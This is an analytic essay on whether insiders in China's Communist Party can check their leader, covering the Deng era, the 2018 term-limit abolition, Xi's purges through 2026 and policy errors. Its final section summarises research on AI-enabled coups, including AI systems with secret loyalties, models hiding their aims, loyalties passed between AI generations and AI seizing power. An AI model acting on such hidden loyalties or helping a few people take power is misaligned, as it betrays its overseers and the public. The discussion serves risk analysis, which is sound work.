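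In 1988 inflation reached nearly 19% as the government tried to free prices, and Zhao lost much of his influence over the economy. In the spring of 1989 students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Zhao favoured conciliation and opposed martial law. On 16 May he told the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in front of television cameras, that the party still turned to Deng on all big questions. Deng's family took this as a betrayal, and within days Deng approved martial law. On the night of 3 June the army began to clear the city by force, killing at least several hundred people. The Central Committee formally dismissed Zhao later that month. According to Nathan, Deng and the other elders overrode the Politburo to make Jiang Zemin, the party chief in Shanghai, the new general secretary.

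The Politburo therefore looks more like the place where decisions became official than the group that made them. Besley and Kudamatsu concede that it is hard to tell whether the Politburo disciplined Deng, because he never formally led the party. Archigos, the dataset they use to count changes of leader, lists China's rulers in this period as Hua, Deng, Jiang and Hu Jintao, and leaves out Hu Yaobang and Zhao. If Archigos is right, Deng was the ruler who dismissed Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao in 1989, as his deputies and with other elders' support, and Hua is the only ruler whom insiders removed.

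### Did they punish failure or reform?

The inflation of 1988 might count as the kind of failure that leads to a leader's removal in Besley and Kudamatsu's model, but Deng kept his position even though he had pressed for the price reform. He had also supported Hua's industrial plan of 1978, which the party cut back the next year because China could not afford it. Deng held the most power in both cases and escaped blame for both the inflation and the failed plan.

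Hu Yaobang and Zhao both fell more for tolerating dissent than for their economic results. China's economy had grown by about 10% a year for most of the 1980s. The elders seem to have removed them because they thought them a danger to the party's rule, so the removals protected the selectorate's hold on power and did little to improve policy for anyone else. The removals also ended the most serious attempt at political reform. At the 1987 party congress, Zhao had proposed separating party officials from a professional civil service, in line with Deng's 1980 speech, and the plan had barely started when he fell.

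In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian argues that leaders in the 1980s had to stay on good terms with a top leader who was suspicious, hard to read and often changed his mind. They were not competing over policy platforms. A leader who sees his predecessor dismissed for losing the top leader's favor learns to watch his patron rather than the results of his own policies.

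Jiang's first years suggest that he drew this lesson, though he misjudged which patron to watch. Fewsmith tells the story in *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, his 2018 exchange with fellow political scientist Nathan. With the fate of his two predecessors in mind, Jiang followed the cautious elders who had backed him, and in 1991 he ignored Deng's efforts to revive market reform. Deng came close to replacing him. Early in 1992 Deng toured southern China to call for faster reform, the army openly took his side, and Jiang changed course. Economic growth rose from about 4% in 1990 to about 14% in 1992, though the recovery had already begun in 1991.

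This is the closest China came after Mao to a working internal check, because the threat of removal changed a policy without having to be carried out. But the threat came from an 87-year-old man who no longer held any office, and it depended on his reputation and his friends in the army. The check could not outlast him, and it would have worked just as well if he had been wrong about the policy.

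### The handovers of 2002 and 2012

Deng also arranged who would follow Jiang. In 1992 he had Hu Jintao, then 49, promoted to the Standing Committee, and decided that Hu would take over after Jiang had served two full terms. Fewsmith says the purpose was to prevent any leader from choosing his own successor. When Qiao Shi had to retire in 1997, he told senior party members that Deng had picked Hu and that the Standing Committee had approved. Jiang could no longer back out of the plan quietly, because insiders all knew about it.

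Jiang gave up the party leadership in November 2002 and the presidency in March 2003. Nathan, writing shortly before, expected him to hand over the Military Commission in March too and to have no further direct role in politics, but Jiang kept the commission until September 2004. He had also enlarged the Standing Committee from seven members to nine, and by Fewsmith's count six of the nine were his allies. Hu Jintao led the party for ten years but never managed to appoint his own followers as the commission's vice-chairmen.

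Jiang's departures from his three posts match the limits on each fairly closely. He left the presidency when the constitution required it. No written rule made him give up the party leadership, but in 1997 he had promised to retire in 2002 in return for an exception to the new retirement age, and everyone knew who would succeed him. The Military Commission had no term limit, and nobody had clearly applied the age rule to it. He stayed there for almost two more years. Fewsmith thinks Jiang had never been stronger than on the day he gave up the party leadership, so if only power had mattered, he should have kept that post too. But he may have given up the title because he could keep much of his power without it.

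Accounts differ on whether he wanted to go. Nathan writes that nobody seriously considered letting him stay. Besley and Kudamatsu cite a report that he tried and failed to persuade his colleagues to let him stay. If true, the report would be much better evidence of an internal check, because insiders would have refused a powerful ruler something he wanted.

The 2012 handover looked tidier. Hu Jintao handed Xi Jinping the leadership of the party and the Military Commission on the same day in November, and the presidency the following March. It was the first time all three posts had changed hands on schedule. Xi had become heir apparent in 2007, when he is widely believed to have beaten Li Keqiang in a straw poll of the Central Committee. Shirk calls this committee the "selectorate" because the party's constitution gives it the right to elect the leaders. But the poll was advisory and its results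 were secret. The final choice was made by a group of current and retired leaders whose exact membership is still unknown.

The succession was rougher behind the scenes. Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, campaigned openly for a higher post. He fell from power in 2012, after his police chief fled to an American consulate and set off events that exposed the part Bo's wife had played in the murder of a British businessman. Xi later accused Bo and Zhou Yongkang, the Standing Committee member in charge of security, of political conspiracy. In an exchange with Nathan, Fewsmith calls the affair a failed coup, while Nathan sees one ambitious man breaking norms that Xi had followed.

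Neither handover depended on how well the departing leader had governed. The first, from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao, may even have made errors harder to correct. Corruption spread under Hu, and an editor at the Central Party School's newspaper wrote that China had made no progress during Hu's decade in office, or had perhaps gone backwards. Fewsmith puts part of the blame on Jiang, who kept much of the power while Hu had the responsibility, so that neither man could rule effectively. Replacing Hu early would have achieved little while Jiang's allies held so many important posts.

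### Were the norms ever more than a balance of power?

Nathan concluded from the 2002 succession that Chinese politics was becoming institutionalised, meaning that formal and informal rules increasingly constrained leaders. The party had settled the handover years in advance and kept to the plan. The new leaders had risen through a selection process that began in the early 1980s, and retired elders and generals had not decided the result. Nathan had strong evidence of who got which post and when, but only from one succession, which was not yet complete.

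Shirk agrees that the system was real and asks why it broke down. She stresses that the rules for the top leaders were unwritten and that a leader could bend them to remove rivals. She describes Jiang as the first ruler of a communist country to leave office without dying or being deposed, though Vietnam's party leader Nguyễn Văn Linh had retired in 1991. In her account, retired leaders interfered in appointments but could also restrain the leader in office. By 2018 that restraint had gone, because Jiang was 91 and Hu Jintao kept out of Xi's way.

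Fewsmith examines who controlled the army, the security services and the party's personnel department. He finds that every leader from Deng onwards tried to put loyal followers in these posts, and concludes that the apparent rules were a temporary balance between people who could not defeat one another. As in Svolik's theory, no independent body could enforce the rules against the leader. The method's weak point is that it infers loyalty from careers. Fewsmith warns that officials who rose through the Communist Youth League, Hu Jintao's old base, were not necessarily Hu's supporters. The theory is also hard to refute, because a leader who obeys a rule can always be called too weak to break it.

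Torigian has argued since his doctoral thesis that weak institutions are the defining feature of one-party states. His evidence, from memoirs and the work of party historians in China, comes closest to showing what leaders said to one another, but it mostly concerns the years just after Mao, before the norms existed. It is strong evidence against Besley and Kudamatsu's account of Hua's fall, but much weaker evidence against Nathan's account of 2002. Torigian says the question is still open for the later handovers, since almost nothing is known about how power passed from Hu Jintao to Xi.

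The four are closer than they first appear. Nathan wrote in 2003 that the rules held partly because nobody had enough power to overturn them, which is most of what Fewsmith believes. In their 2018 exchange, Nathan agreed that collective leadership "was never an institution", and Fewsmith agreed that careers below the top had become more stable. They still disagreed, largely about what "institution" means. Nathan counted Xi's rise as institutional because Xi used established procedures, including the legislature's right to amend the constitution, which he used that year to end the presidential term limit. But a procedure that the ruler controls can be orderly and still not restrain him, so Fewsmith's stricter definition is more useful for judging whether insiders could check the ruler.

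The two views make different predictions when a rule and the balance of power conflict. If norms had some force of their own, they should have protected weak leaders, and strong leaders should have suffered some political damage for breaking them. Hu Jintao's career offers some support for this, since he was weaker than Jiang throughout and still served two full terms, whereas Hu Yaobang and Zhao had lasted only as long as Deng wanted them. But a weak successor may have suited Jiang. Records of the leadership's discussions in 2002 could provide better evidence if they showed whether Jiang's colleagues used the retirement rule against him and whether the generals would have backed him if he had refused to go, but the party has not released them. Without those records, the best test would be a leader who controlled both the party and the army and wanted to stay, and China did not have one until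 Xi.

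## What did China's abolition of presidential term limits in 2018 change?

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, abolished the two-term limit on the presidency on 11 March 2018. The limit was the only written rule that required Xi Jinping to leave any of his three main posts. If he had followed his predecessor's example, he would have given up the party leadership in late 2022 and the presidency in March 2023.

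### The amendment

Article 79 of the constitution gave the president and vice-president the same five-year term as the legislature, and added that they "must not serve more than two consecutive terms". According to NPC Observer's *Annotated Translation* (2018), the 2018 amendment deleted those words and kept the rest of the sentence. It passed with 2,958 votes in favour, two against and three abstentions. One ballot was invalid, and 16 deputies were absent.

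CGTN's *China's top legislature passes constitutional amendment*, a state media report, describes a secret ballot in which Xi cast the first vote. The result is poor evidence of the deputies' views, because the full legislature has never voted down a proposal from the party's leaders. At the same session, the deputies re-elected Xi as president by 2,970 votes to none.

The party made the real decision before the vote. *Only Socialism Can Save China; Only Xi Jinping Can Save Socialism* (Miller 2018) describes a Politburo meeting on 29 September 2017 that appointed a group to draft constitutional changes. The party collected 2,639 suggestions, and the Central Committee approved the package in January 2018. The public learned only about two weeks before the vote that the term limit would be removed. GBH's *Why abolishing China’s presidential term limits is such a big deal* (2018) reports that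 the news alarmed party intellectuals, but that censorship hid almost all debate.

The party's official reason for abolishing the limit was consistency with Xi's other two posts, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, neither of which had a term limit. It also argued that having one person hold all three posts would make the leadership more stable. The party's newspaper, People's Daily, said on 1 March that the change did not mean life tenure for leaders.

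### Was it a formality, a signal or a confirmation?

The party could also have made the rules consistent by limiting the other two posts. Wu Guoguang, a political scientist quoted by GBH, argued for this. He pointed out that no Chinese law required one person to hold all three posts, and that different people had held them for most of Communist rule.

The party also kept the two-term limits on the premier and the chairman of the legislature, and the same amendments created a new one for the head of the State Supervision Commission, an anti-corruption agency. Miller concludes that the purpose was to let Xi stay beyond 2023, which fits the evidence much better than a general wish for tidy rules.

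But Xi didn't need the presidency to stay in power, as the China analyst Charles Parton points out in RUSI's *Amendments to the Constitution Underline Xi's Consolidation of Power*. Xi could have kept control of the party and the army after 2022 and let someone else be president, as Deng had done. On this view, the amendment confirmed power that Xi already had.

Xi had already gained a great deal of power before the term limits were abolished. His anti-corruption campaign had brought down Zhou Yongkang, the former security chief, and two former vice-chairmen of the Military Commission. In 2017 it also removed Sun Zhengcai, a Politburo member whom many observers had considered a possible successor. Xi had broken up the army's powerful headquarters departments and put himself in charge of new party bodies for economic reform and security. The party named him its "core" in 2016 and wrote his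 "Thought" into its own constitution in October 2017. The congress that month promoted no successor, although each of Xi's two predecessors had one in place by that stage.

By prosecuting retired leaders, Xi had probably also made his own retirement more dangerous, which gave him another reason to stay.

The amendment still mattered as a signal. Shirk calls it a clear sign that Xi planned to stay beyond 2023. Until then, ambitious officials could expect a vacancy in 2022 and might have begun to court likely successors, as Mexican officials did in a president's sixth year. After March 2018, they had good reason to keep courting Xi. Parton adds that signaling so early may also have been a sign of weakness, since a leader with no opposition would not have needed to.

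Ending the scheduled vacancy also removed a reason for rivals to wait. The minister in the earlier example valued the top office at 100, would lose 50 in a failed coup, and had a one-in-five chance of inheriting the office if he waited. He will prefer a coup only if its chance of success is above 47%, but that threshold falls to 33% if the office will never be vacant. A ruler who abolishes his own term limit therefore has to make a coup harder than before. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether Xi reasoned this way, but his later purges of the army are consistent with it.

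Miller is more cautious about how much changed. She thinks the party elite gave Xi extra authority in 2012 because policy had stalled under Hu Jintao, and that his chance of staying longer depended on achieving the party's goals. That would let insiders check his power by withdrawing their support if he failed. Zhang Xixian, a scholar at the Central Party School, similarly told GBH that a party congress could refuse another term to a leader who performed badly.

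### The third term

The next congress met in October 2022, and on 23 October the new Central Committee approved Xi's third term as general secretary. In March 2023 the legislature unanimously gave him a third term as president.

Xi was 69, a year over the customary retirement age, and he applied the custom to others as it suited him. General Zhang Youxia, a close ally, stayed on the Politburo at 72. Premier Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, another member of the Standing Committee, left the Central Committee at 67, although both were young enough for another term. Li also had to give up the premiership in March 2023, because the 2018 amendment had lifted the constitution's two-term limit for the president but not for the premier.

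In ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023), the political analyst Neil Thomas argues that Xi's gains at the congress left him strong enough to survive policy errors and a weak economy. If so, insiders had become less able to punish failure, the opposite of what Zhang Xixian's argument would imply.

### The purges of 2023 to 2026

The removals that followed included people Xi had promoted himself. He dismissed his foreign minister, Qin Gang, and his defence minister, Li Shangfu, in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had supervised political loyalty in the army.

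In January 2026 the authorities next ordered an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the commission's senior vice-chairman, and General Liu Zhenli, according to The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026). Both men lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August, and the Politburo expelled them from the party and the army in September. The charges included corruption and disloyalty.

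The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October 2026 and confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, including Zhang and another Politburo member, Ma Xingrui. *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reports that attendance was the lowest at such a meeting in decades.

| | Full members | Alternates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected in October 2022 | 205 | 171 | 376 |
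| Attended in October 2025 | 168 | 147 | 315 |
| Attended in October 2026 | 162 | 117 | 279 |

Some of the 162 full members who attended the plenum were alternates in 2022, so fewer than 162 of the original 205 were present. According to IANS's *Empty seats at China’s plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), a summary of an article in The Diplomat, 37 full members have been removed since 2022. Nearly 20 more were absent, only three of whom were formally under investigation. Illness may explain some of the absences.

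Xi has overseen the removal of 18% of the full members of the Central Committee, the body with the formal right to replace him. Chen Gang, a political scientist quoted by Loo, thinks the committee's approval of the expulsions shows that the party as a whole supports the campaign. But members who could be expelled next have a strong reason to approve the expulsions, whatever they think of them.

The Military Commission began the term with seven members and has lost five. Loo reports that only Xi and General Zhang Shengmin remain active. IANS gives a higher number of filled posts, but it also calls Zhang Shengmin the only remaining vice-chairman and agrees that the October meeting added nobody to the commission. The meeting did elect Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which had been without a military officer since Zhang Youxia's fall.

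It is hard to tell whether the purges reflect strength or weakness. In Sudduth's model, rulers purge when the danger of a coup is low, so removing the most senior generals would suggest that Xi thought they could not resist. IANS's *Empty seats cast shadow over Chinese Communist Party's plenum* (2026) instead reports The Diplomat's view that Xi has made many enemies and may face a challenge. Both could be true, because officers who dislike Xi still have to find one another, and the continuing investigations give them more reason to fear that a colleague would report them.

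The purges have also left gaps in the army's command. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) cites observers who believe acting or unconfirmed officers hold many senior posts. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reports doubts about whether the army is ready for war, especially over Taiwan. Temporary commanders may be reluctant to tell Xi that a plan would fail.

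Most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term at the next party congress, due in the second half of 2027. That term would last until 2032, when he will be 79, and he still has no obvious successor. Lawrence (2018), in *China's Communist Party Absorbs More of the State*, noted that many analysts expected the amendment to make a succession crisis more likely. The party would probably survive his death, as most autocracies do when a ruler dies, but his colleagues would have to choose a new leader without an heir or an agreed timetable.

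### Zero-Covid and its reversal

The zero-Covid policy is the clearest test of how the party corrects a major error under Xi. It lasted from the lockdown of Wuhan in January 2020 to December 2022. Officials tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. At first the policy saved many lives, and by the end of 2021 China had officially recorded fewer than 5,000 deaths from Covid.

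By early 2022 the case for zero-Covid was much weaker. Vaccines could prevent most deaths, and the new Omicron variant spread so easily that containing it required far more disruption. Shanghai, a city of 25 million people, spent about two months in lockdown that spring. In May the Politburo Standing Committee told officials to fight any attempt to question the policy. Later that month Li Keqiang warned officials that the economy was in some ways worse off than in 2020. The economy grew by 3% that year, against a target of about 5.5%.

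Party insiders had a formal opportunity to hold Xi responsible at the October congress, but they gave him a third term. They also promoted Li Qiang, who had run Shanghai during the lockdown, to second place in the party.

The government eased some rules on 11 November. On 24 November, a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims. Protests spread to several cities, and some protesters in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government abandoned most of the remaining restrictions.

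The protests probably hastened the decision, but they can't be the only reason, because the easing had already begun. Infections were also at record levels, and local governments were running short of money for tests and quarantine. The leadership's discussions are secret, so outsiders don't know whether insiders pressed Xi to change course. The visible pressure came from the public, as it had in Franco's Spain.

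So a ruler who was hard to remove did abandon a failing policy, but the government had prepared badly for the change. In November only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster dose, even though an outbreak in Hong Kong that spring had killed more than 9,000 people, most of them elderly and not fully vaccinated. The authorities reported roughly 80,000 hospital deaths over the following two months. Most outside estimates of the full toll are between 1 and 2 million.

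Many of those people might have died whenever China reopened, but a vaccination campaign during 2022 could have saved a large number. The delay therefore did harm partly through months of lockdown and lost income, and partly because the government failed to use those months to prepare. Officials had little reason to plan publicly for the end of a policy they were forbidden to question.

The zero-Covid policy as a whole compares well with outcomes elsewhere. Even 2 million deaths would be about 0.14% of China's population, while the United States had by then reported deaths equal to about 0.33% of its population. The error was keeping the policy too long and ending it without preparation, not adopting it in 2020.

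Vietnam, where leaders still shared power more evenly, gave up zero-Covid in the autumn of 2021, more than a year before China. This is only weak evidence that collective leadership corrects errors faster, because the Delta variant had already overwhelmed hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Vietnam's leaders had less choice.

Keeping the term limits might not have ended the zero-COVID policy much sooner. A new leader taking over in the autumn of 2022 would have had less reason than Xi to defend it, but could hardly have acted much faster than Xi, who reversed it within seven weeks of the party congress. An expected handover would have made a large difference only if it had encouraged officials to speak up earlier that year.

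### The property slump

China's treatment of its property developers is a less dramatic case. Developers had borrowed heavily for years to build, and by 2020 their debts threatened the banks. In August of that year regulators tried to correct this by setting three limits on developers' debts, known as the "three red lines", and restricting new borrowing by companies that crossed them.

It also exposed how many developers needed new loans and buyers' deposits to finish flats they had already sold. Evergrande, one of the largest, defaulted in December 2021. In the summer of 2022, buyers in dozens of cities threatened to stop paying their mortgages on unfinished homes. The government announced a broad support package that November, eleven months after the default, but the market kept falling. The Politburo did not call for a halt to the decline until September 2024. According to official figures,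 sales of new buildings fell from about 1.8 billion square metres in 2021 to less than 1 billion in 2024.

Xi's personal authority may have slowed the response. He had repeated since 2016 that houses were for living in, not for speculation, so an official who proposed an early rescue risked appearing to contradict him. But leaders may also have accepted a slump to reduce debt. Developers had built too many homes in many cities, and the population had begun to shrink, so sales would have fallen under any policy. Democracies have also responded slowly to property crashes. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the correction was late than that one-man rule delayed it.

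### Can the party correct itself?

The party claims to have its own way to correct errors. In 1945 a visiting politician, Huang Yanpei, asked Mao how the Communists would escape the cycle in which Chinese dynasties rose and decayed. Mao answered that the people would supervise the government. Xi has added a second answer, "self-reform", in which the party finds and deals with its own faults.

Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) presents both answers as the party's unique discoveries. In it, the Central Committee credits Xi's leadership with ending lax discipline and removing serious hidden dangers from the party, the state and the army. Shortly before the meeting, Xi wrote that the party should put officials' power in "an institutional cage", according to The Straits Times' *Tougher discipline, and Xi’s authority, key at China’s Communist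 Party’s fifth plenum* (2026).

This claim has some merit. Corruption had spread widely under Hu Jintao, and insiders who profit from corruption are unlikely to remove a leader for tolerating it. A powerful ruler can discipline people whom a committee of equals would protect. Dismissing a general who sells promotions or buys faulty equipment corrects a real failure.

But self-reform works only on people below Xi. The party's discipline commission operates under a leadership that he heads, and in practice it cannot investigate him without his consent. If one of his policies fails, the party can use self-reform to punish the officials who carried it out, but not to replace him.

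Xi appointed six generals and admirals to the Central Military Commission in 2022, after ten years of fighting corruption, and has since removed five of them. If the charges against them are true, five of his six choices were bad, and nobody could hold him responsible. If the charges are false, the purges were not correcting errors. Corruption may also be so common among senior officers that investigators could find evidence against almost anyone, in which case the charges don't explain why he removed these five.

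Harsh discipline can also hide errors. Jean Christopher Mittelstaedt, a China scholar quoted by Loo, argues that officials who face punishment for both mistakes and inaction focus on visible compliance, such as documenting everything and reporting the numbers their superiors want. Other analysts told Loo that officials have become afraid to experiment. Xi evidently sees part of the problem, since he has complained of "two-faced" officials who praise his orders and then ignore them. In The Week's *Empty seats in the Great Hall* (2026), the columnist Han Yong Hong describes a contradiction between Xi's great power at the top and his failure to win real loyalty below.

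These are experts' judgements rather than measurements of how often officials conceal bad news, but they are consistent with Parton's 2018 warning that a more powerful leader would listen less and hear less criticism. The experts also describe a milder form of the fear that spread among officials after Lushan in 1959.

### Did the amendment slow China's economy?

China's economy has grown more slowly since 2018, but the slowdown began long before the amendment. Official growth fell from 10.6% in 2010 to 6.9% in 2017, or about half a percentage point a year, and then to 5% in 2024, or about a quarter of a point a year. These figures show no sharp break in 2018, though economists have doubts about them and growth has less room to fall once it is low.

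Other causes also contributed. The working-age population was shrinking, and after decades of heavy investment each new road or factory added less to output. The United States began imposing large tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and the pandemic and the property slump followed. The Egmont Institute's *The (In)Auspicious Number Four* lists high youth unemployment, low consumer confidence and growing local government debt among the problems of 2025. Xi's decisions probably made some of these problems worse, but any Chinese leader would have faced several of them.

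In October 2025 the Central Committee approved a proposal for the 2026–30 plan without an explicit annual growth target. The 2021–25 plan had no numerical target for average growth either, but Chen and Shi (2026), in *China's Fourth Plenum 2025*, interpret the latest omission as a sign of reduced confidence.

Research on personalist rule can't settle what the amendment changed. The penalty that Blattman and colleagues found, about 1% of income in the first year, would be almost impossible to detect in one country during a trade war and a pandemic. Xi had also been concentrating power for more than five years before the amendment, so 2018 is a misleading starting point. Even if the two-term limit had remained, he could have kept control of the party and the army after 2022 and followed much the same economic policies with someone else as president.

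## How could AI free a ruler from dependence on the inner elite?

A purge changes which insiders can remove a ruler, but he still depends on insiders. Xi Jinping has removed five of the seven members of China's Central Military Commission, but he still needs officers to command the army. Salazar had to replace the officers who plotted against him with other officers, and men Khrushchev had promoted helped to depose him.

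Artificial intelligence (AI) might end a ruler's need for insiders. They can depose him because he relies on them to command soldiers, run ministries, collect revenue and report on one another. If enough of them stop doing this work, he loses power. If computer systems and robots did the work instead and took orders from him alone, the insiders could still meet and vote against him, but they could no longer remove him by refusing to cooperate.

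### How a few people could use AI to take power

The most detailed version of this argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. They begin by noting that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern, and a large workforce to run the economy. This spreads power through society, because these people can refuse orders they dislike.

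They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking computers, along with robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they described this as far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They estimated that by 2030 a company might be able to run millions of copies of such a system around the clock.

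A leader could replace his staff with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Developers could build in that loyalty, which a leader has to win and keep from human soldiers. Forethought expects many people to insist that military and government systems also obey the law, but doubts that they will always succeed. Leaders want loyal systems and often have the formal authority to demand them. Laws, orders and moral norms also conflict, so it is hard to specify when a system should refuse. In one scenario, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. An army at war might deploy such robots before anyone had decided which should take priority.

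AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their aims until they can act on them, though this kind of deception is still easy to discover. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. The head of an AI company could tell one generation to build a hidden loyalty into the next, and each generation could pass it on until the army was using the systems, without any human engineer knowing.

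A third danger is that a few people keep the strongest systems for themselves. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers able to build the most advanced AI, and their executives or government officials may restrict access on security grounds. Someone with much better AI than everyone else could hack and take over an army's automated weapons, or use the AI to design and build new weapons without employees who might raise the alarm.

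None of these routes requires control of a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Coups often succeed because they seem certain to, and AI could also help create that impression. In another of the scenarios, officers hack the AI system that advises the armed forces, and it tells everyone that the coup already has broad support.

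Once in power, the new ruler could use AI to replace everyone who serves him, including his closest allies, which would leave him with no selectorate.

This argument is about possible futures, and it is supported by scenarios and evidence from past coups. It also assumes that developers can make AI systems loyal to a chosen person. According to the paper, if they try and fail without noticing, the coup might succeed for a while and the AI systems might then take power themselves.

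### What changes for a ruler who is already in power?

Forethought says the danger exists in autocracies as well as democracies, but its scenarios mostly involve a president, a general or a company head overthrowing a constitutional government. A sitting autocrat has an easier task because he already controls the state and only has to stop insiders from taking it from him.

An autocrat would also meet less resistance than an elected leader when he demanded that AI systems obey him, because he faces weaker courts, legislatures and newspapers. A one-party state might not need to hide the arrangement. China's army already serves the party rather than the state, so its commanders could openly require automated weapons to serve the party too. If one man controlled the party, the weapons would in practice obey him.

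A ruler would also need to automate only a small part of his forces. Saddam Hussein kept a Special Republican Guard to watch his other forces, but its officers could in principle have turned on him. An automated guard for the palace and the capital could do the same job with no officers for plotters to win over, and the rest of the army could remain human.

AI systems with secret loyalties would let a ruler trap his opponents. Suppose the generals believe that they command the army's automated weapons, but the weapons follow the ruler whenever his orders conflict with theirs. The generals would discover this only when they tried to depose him. Until then, their power to remove him would appear intact. A security chief might also use this method to overthrow the ruler, by arranging for the ruler's own guard to obey somebody else.

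If the ruler alone controlled the best AI systems, he could also influence what insiders expect of one another, and so whether any of them would join a plot. For example, if they all relied on an AI adviser he controlled, he could have it tell each of them that the others were loyal.

### States that no longer need people

AI could end this dependence without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served people's interests largely because they needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. It draws on Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of more responsive government to this need. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others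 overthrow the government. If AI does the work states need people for, and does it more cheaply, states lose these reasons to care what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate partly for fear that rival states will do so first. They also list reasons that would appeal to any autocrat. As long as he can control them, AI systems do not take bribes, object to orders on principle or form the independent power bases that insiders need to depose him.

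A ruler who needs people is less likely to treat them well than this suggests. Mao's government depended on peasants for its grain, yet tens of millions of them starved. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work together, which peasants under Mao could not do. In an autocracy, insiders are usually best able to do this, so they may lose the most power to automation, though ordinary citizens may suffer a greater loss of welfare.

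### What would change in the model?

Besley and Kudamatsu's model shows more precisely how automation would affect a bad leader. The table uses the earlier worked example, with a continuity probability (p) of 0.9. The sizes of the changes are invented to illustrate the direction of each effect.

| Work that AI takes over | Change in the example | Chance that a bad leader behaves well, before | After |
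|---|---|---|---|
| Using force | Repression costs 5 instead of 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Running offices | The ruler has to bribe three insiders instead of nine | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Watching insiders | A plot has a 19% chance of staying secret instead of 59% | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Producing revenue | Control of the state's revenue is worth 40 to each insider instead of 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The starting values differ because each row gives the ruler a different protection against removal.

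### Soldiers and police

A ruler who uses force against insiders has to pay the people who carry it out, and risks a refusal like the one that ended Thanom's rule in Thailand. This payment and risk make up much of the cost of repression, b. Machines that could not refuse would push b towards zero, and with it the chance that a bad leader behaves well. In the example, each unit that b falls below 18 lowers that chance by five percentage points, so even partial automation does harm.

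Easier repression may also lead to worse decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression and bad decisions reinforce each other, and its examples include Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait. A key point in the paper is that better-informed subordinates in such regimes have no chance to stop a disastrous order.

Automated force could also change the continuity probability, in a direction that depends on whom the machines obey. If they obey only the ruler, his colleagues might lose control of the state when he goes, because nothing would keep their opponents out. They would then have more to fear from dismissing him, which gives a ruler reason to prefer such machines. If the machines instead obey whoever holds the office, the ruling group keeps its weapons when it changes its leader, and removing him becomes safer.

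In late 2026, repression still depends on people. After the protests of 2022, Iran's government installed AI-driven street cameras to catch women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, report that women kept defying the code and that the cameras did not stop millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The regime survived because armed men, including foreign militias, were willing to fire on the crowds. The death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues more generally that even when a regime can detect dissent, its enforcers can still shirk, defect or disobey.

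Rulers still depend on their officers, even though weapons have become more autonomous. Some drones in the war in Ukraine can steer themselves to a target at the end of a flight, but people still launch them, supply them and choose where to send them. No ruler is publicly known to have used autonomous weapons to defeat a mutiny or a coup.

AI has so far done more to help police find people than to replace the police. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, Feldstein (2026) lists scale, speed and efficiency as AI's advantages for repression, but adds that activists use it to organise and expose corruption.

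The best measurements are now several years old. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Rulers elsewhere can import the same tools. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China after unrest at home. Political institutions tended to weaken around the time of the imports, but the imports may not have been the cause.

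Both studies concern public unrest, and controlling it could either strengthen or weaken the internal check. A ruling group that can control crowds has a better chance of keeping power when it changes its leader, so p rises and insiders can remove him more safely. But in the models of Gilli and Li and of Dorsch and Maarek, insiders sometimes replace a bad ruler because they fear a revolt. If the public stays quiet whatever he does, they lose that reason to replace him.

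### Administrators

An official who thinks a policy is harmful can delay it, leak it or carry it out half-heartedly. A ruler who expects this may choose a policy that officials will accept, as in Dragu and Polborn's model. Software that carried out every order in full would remove that restraint.

Relying on AI instead of insiders would also leave fewer people whose support the ruler has to buy. In the worked example, bribery was worthwhile for the leader with three insiders but not with nine, so a bad leader who could do without six of the nine would have much less reason to behave well.

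Automation could also make corruption more profitable. Suppose a bad leader used to lose 5 on every rent to officials' reluctance and their share of the takings, and software now saves him that amount. If insiders can freely dismiss him, the chance that he behaves well stays at 0.90, because his future rents grow as much as the one he is tempted to take now. But if he can stay in office by paying 15 for repression, that chance falls from 0.75 to 0.50, because he gets a larger rent for the same 15.

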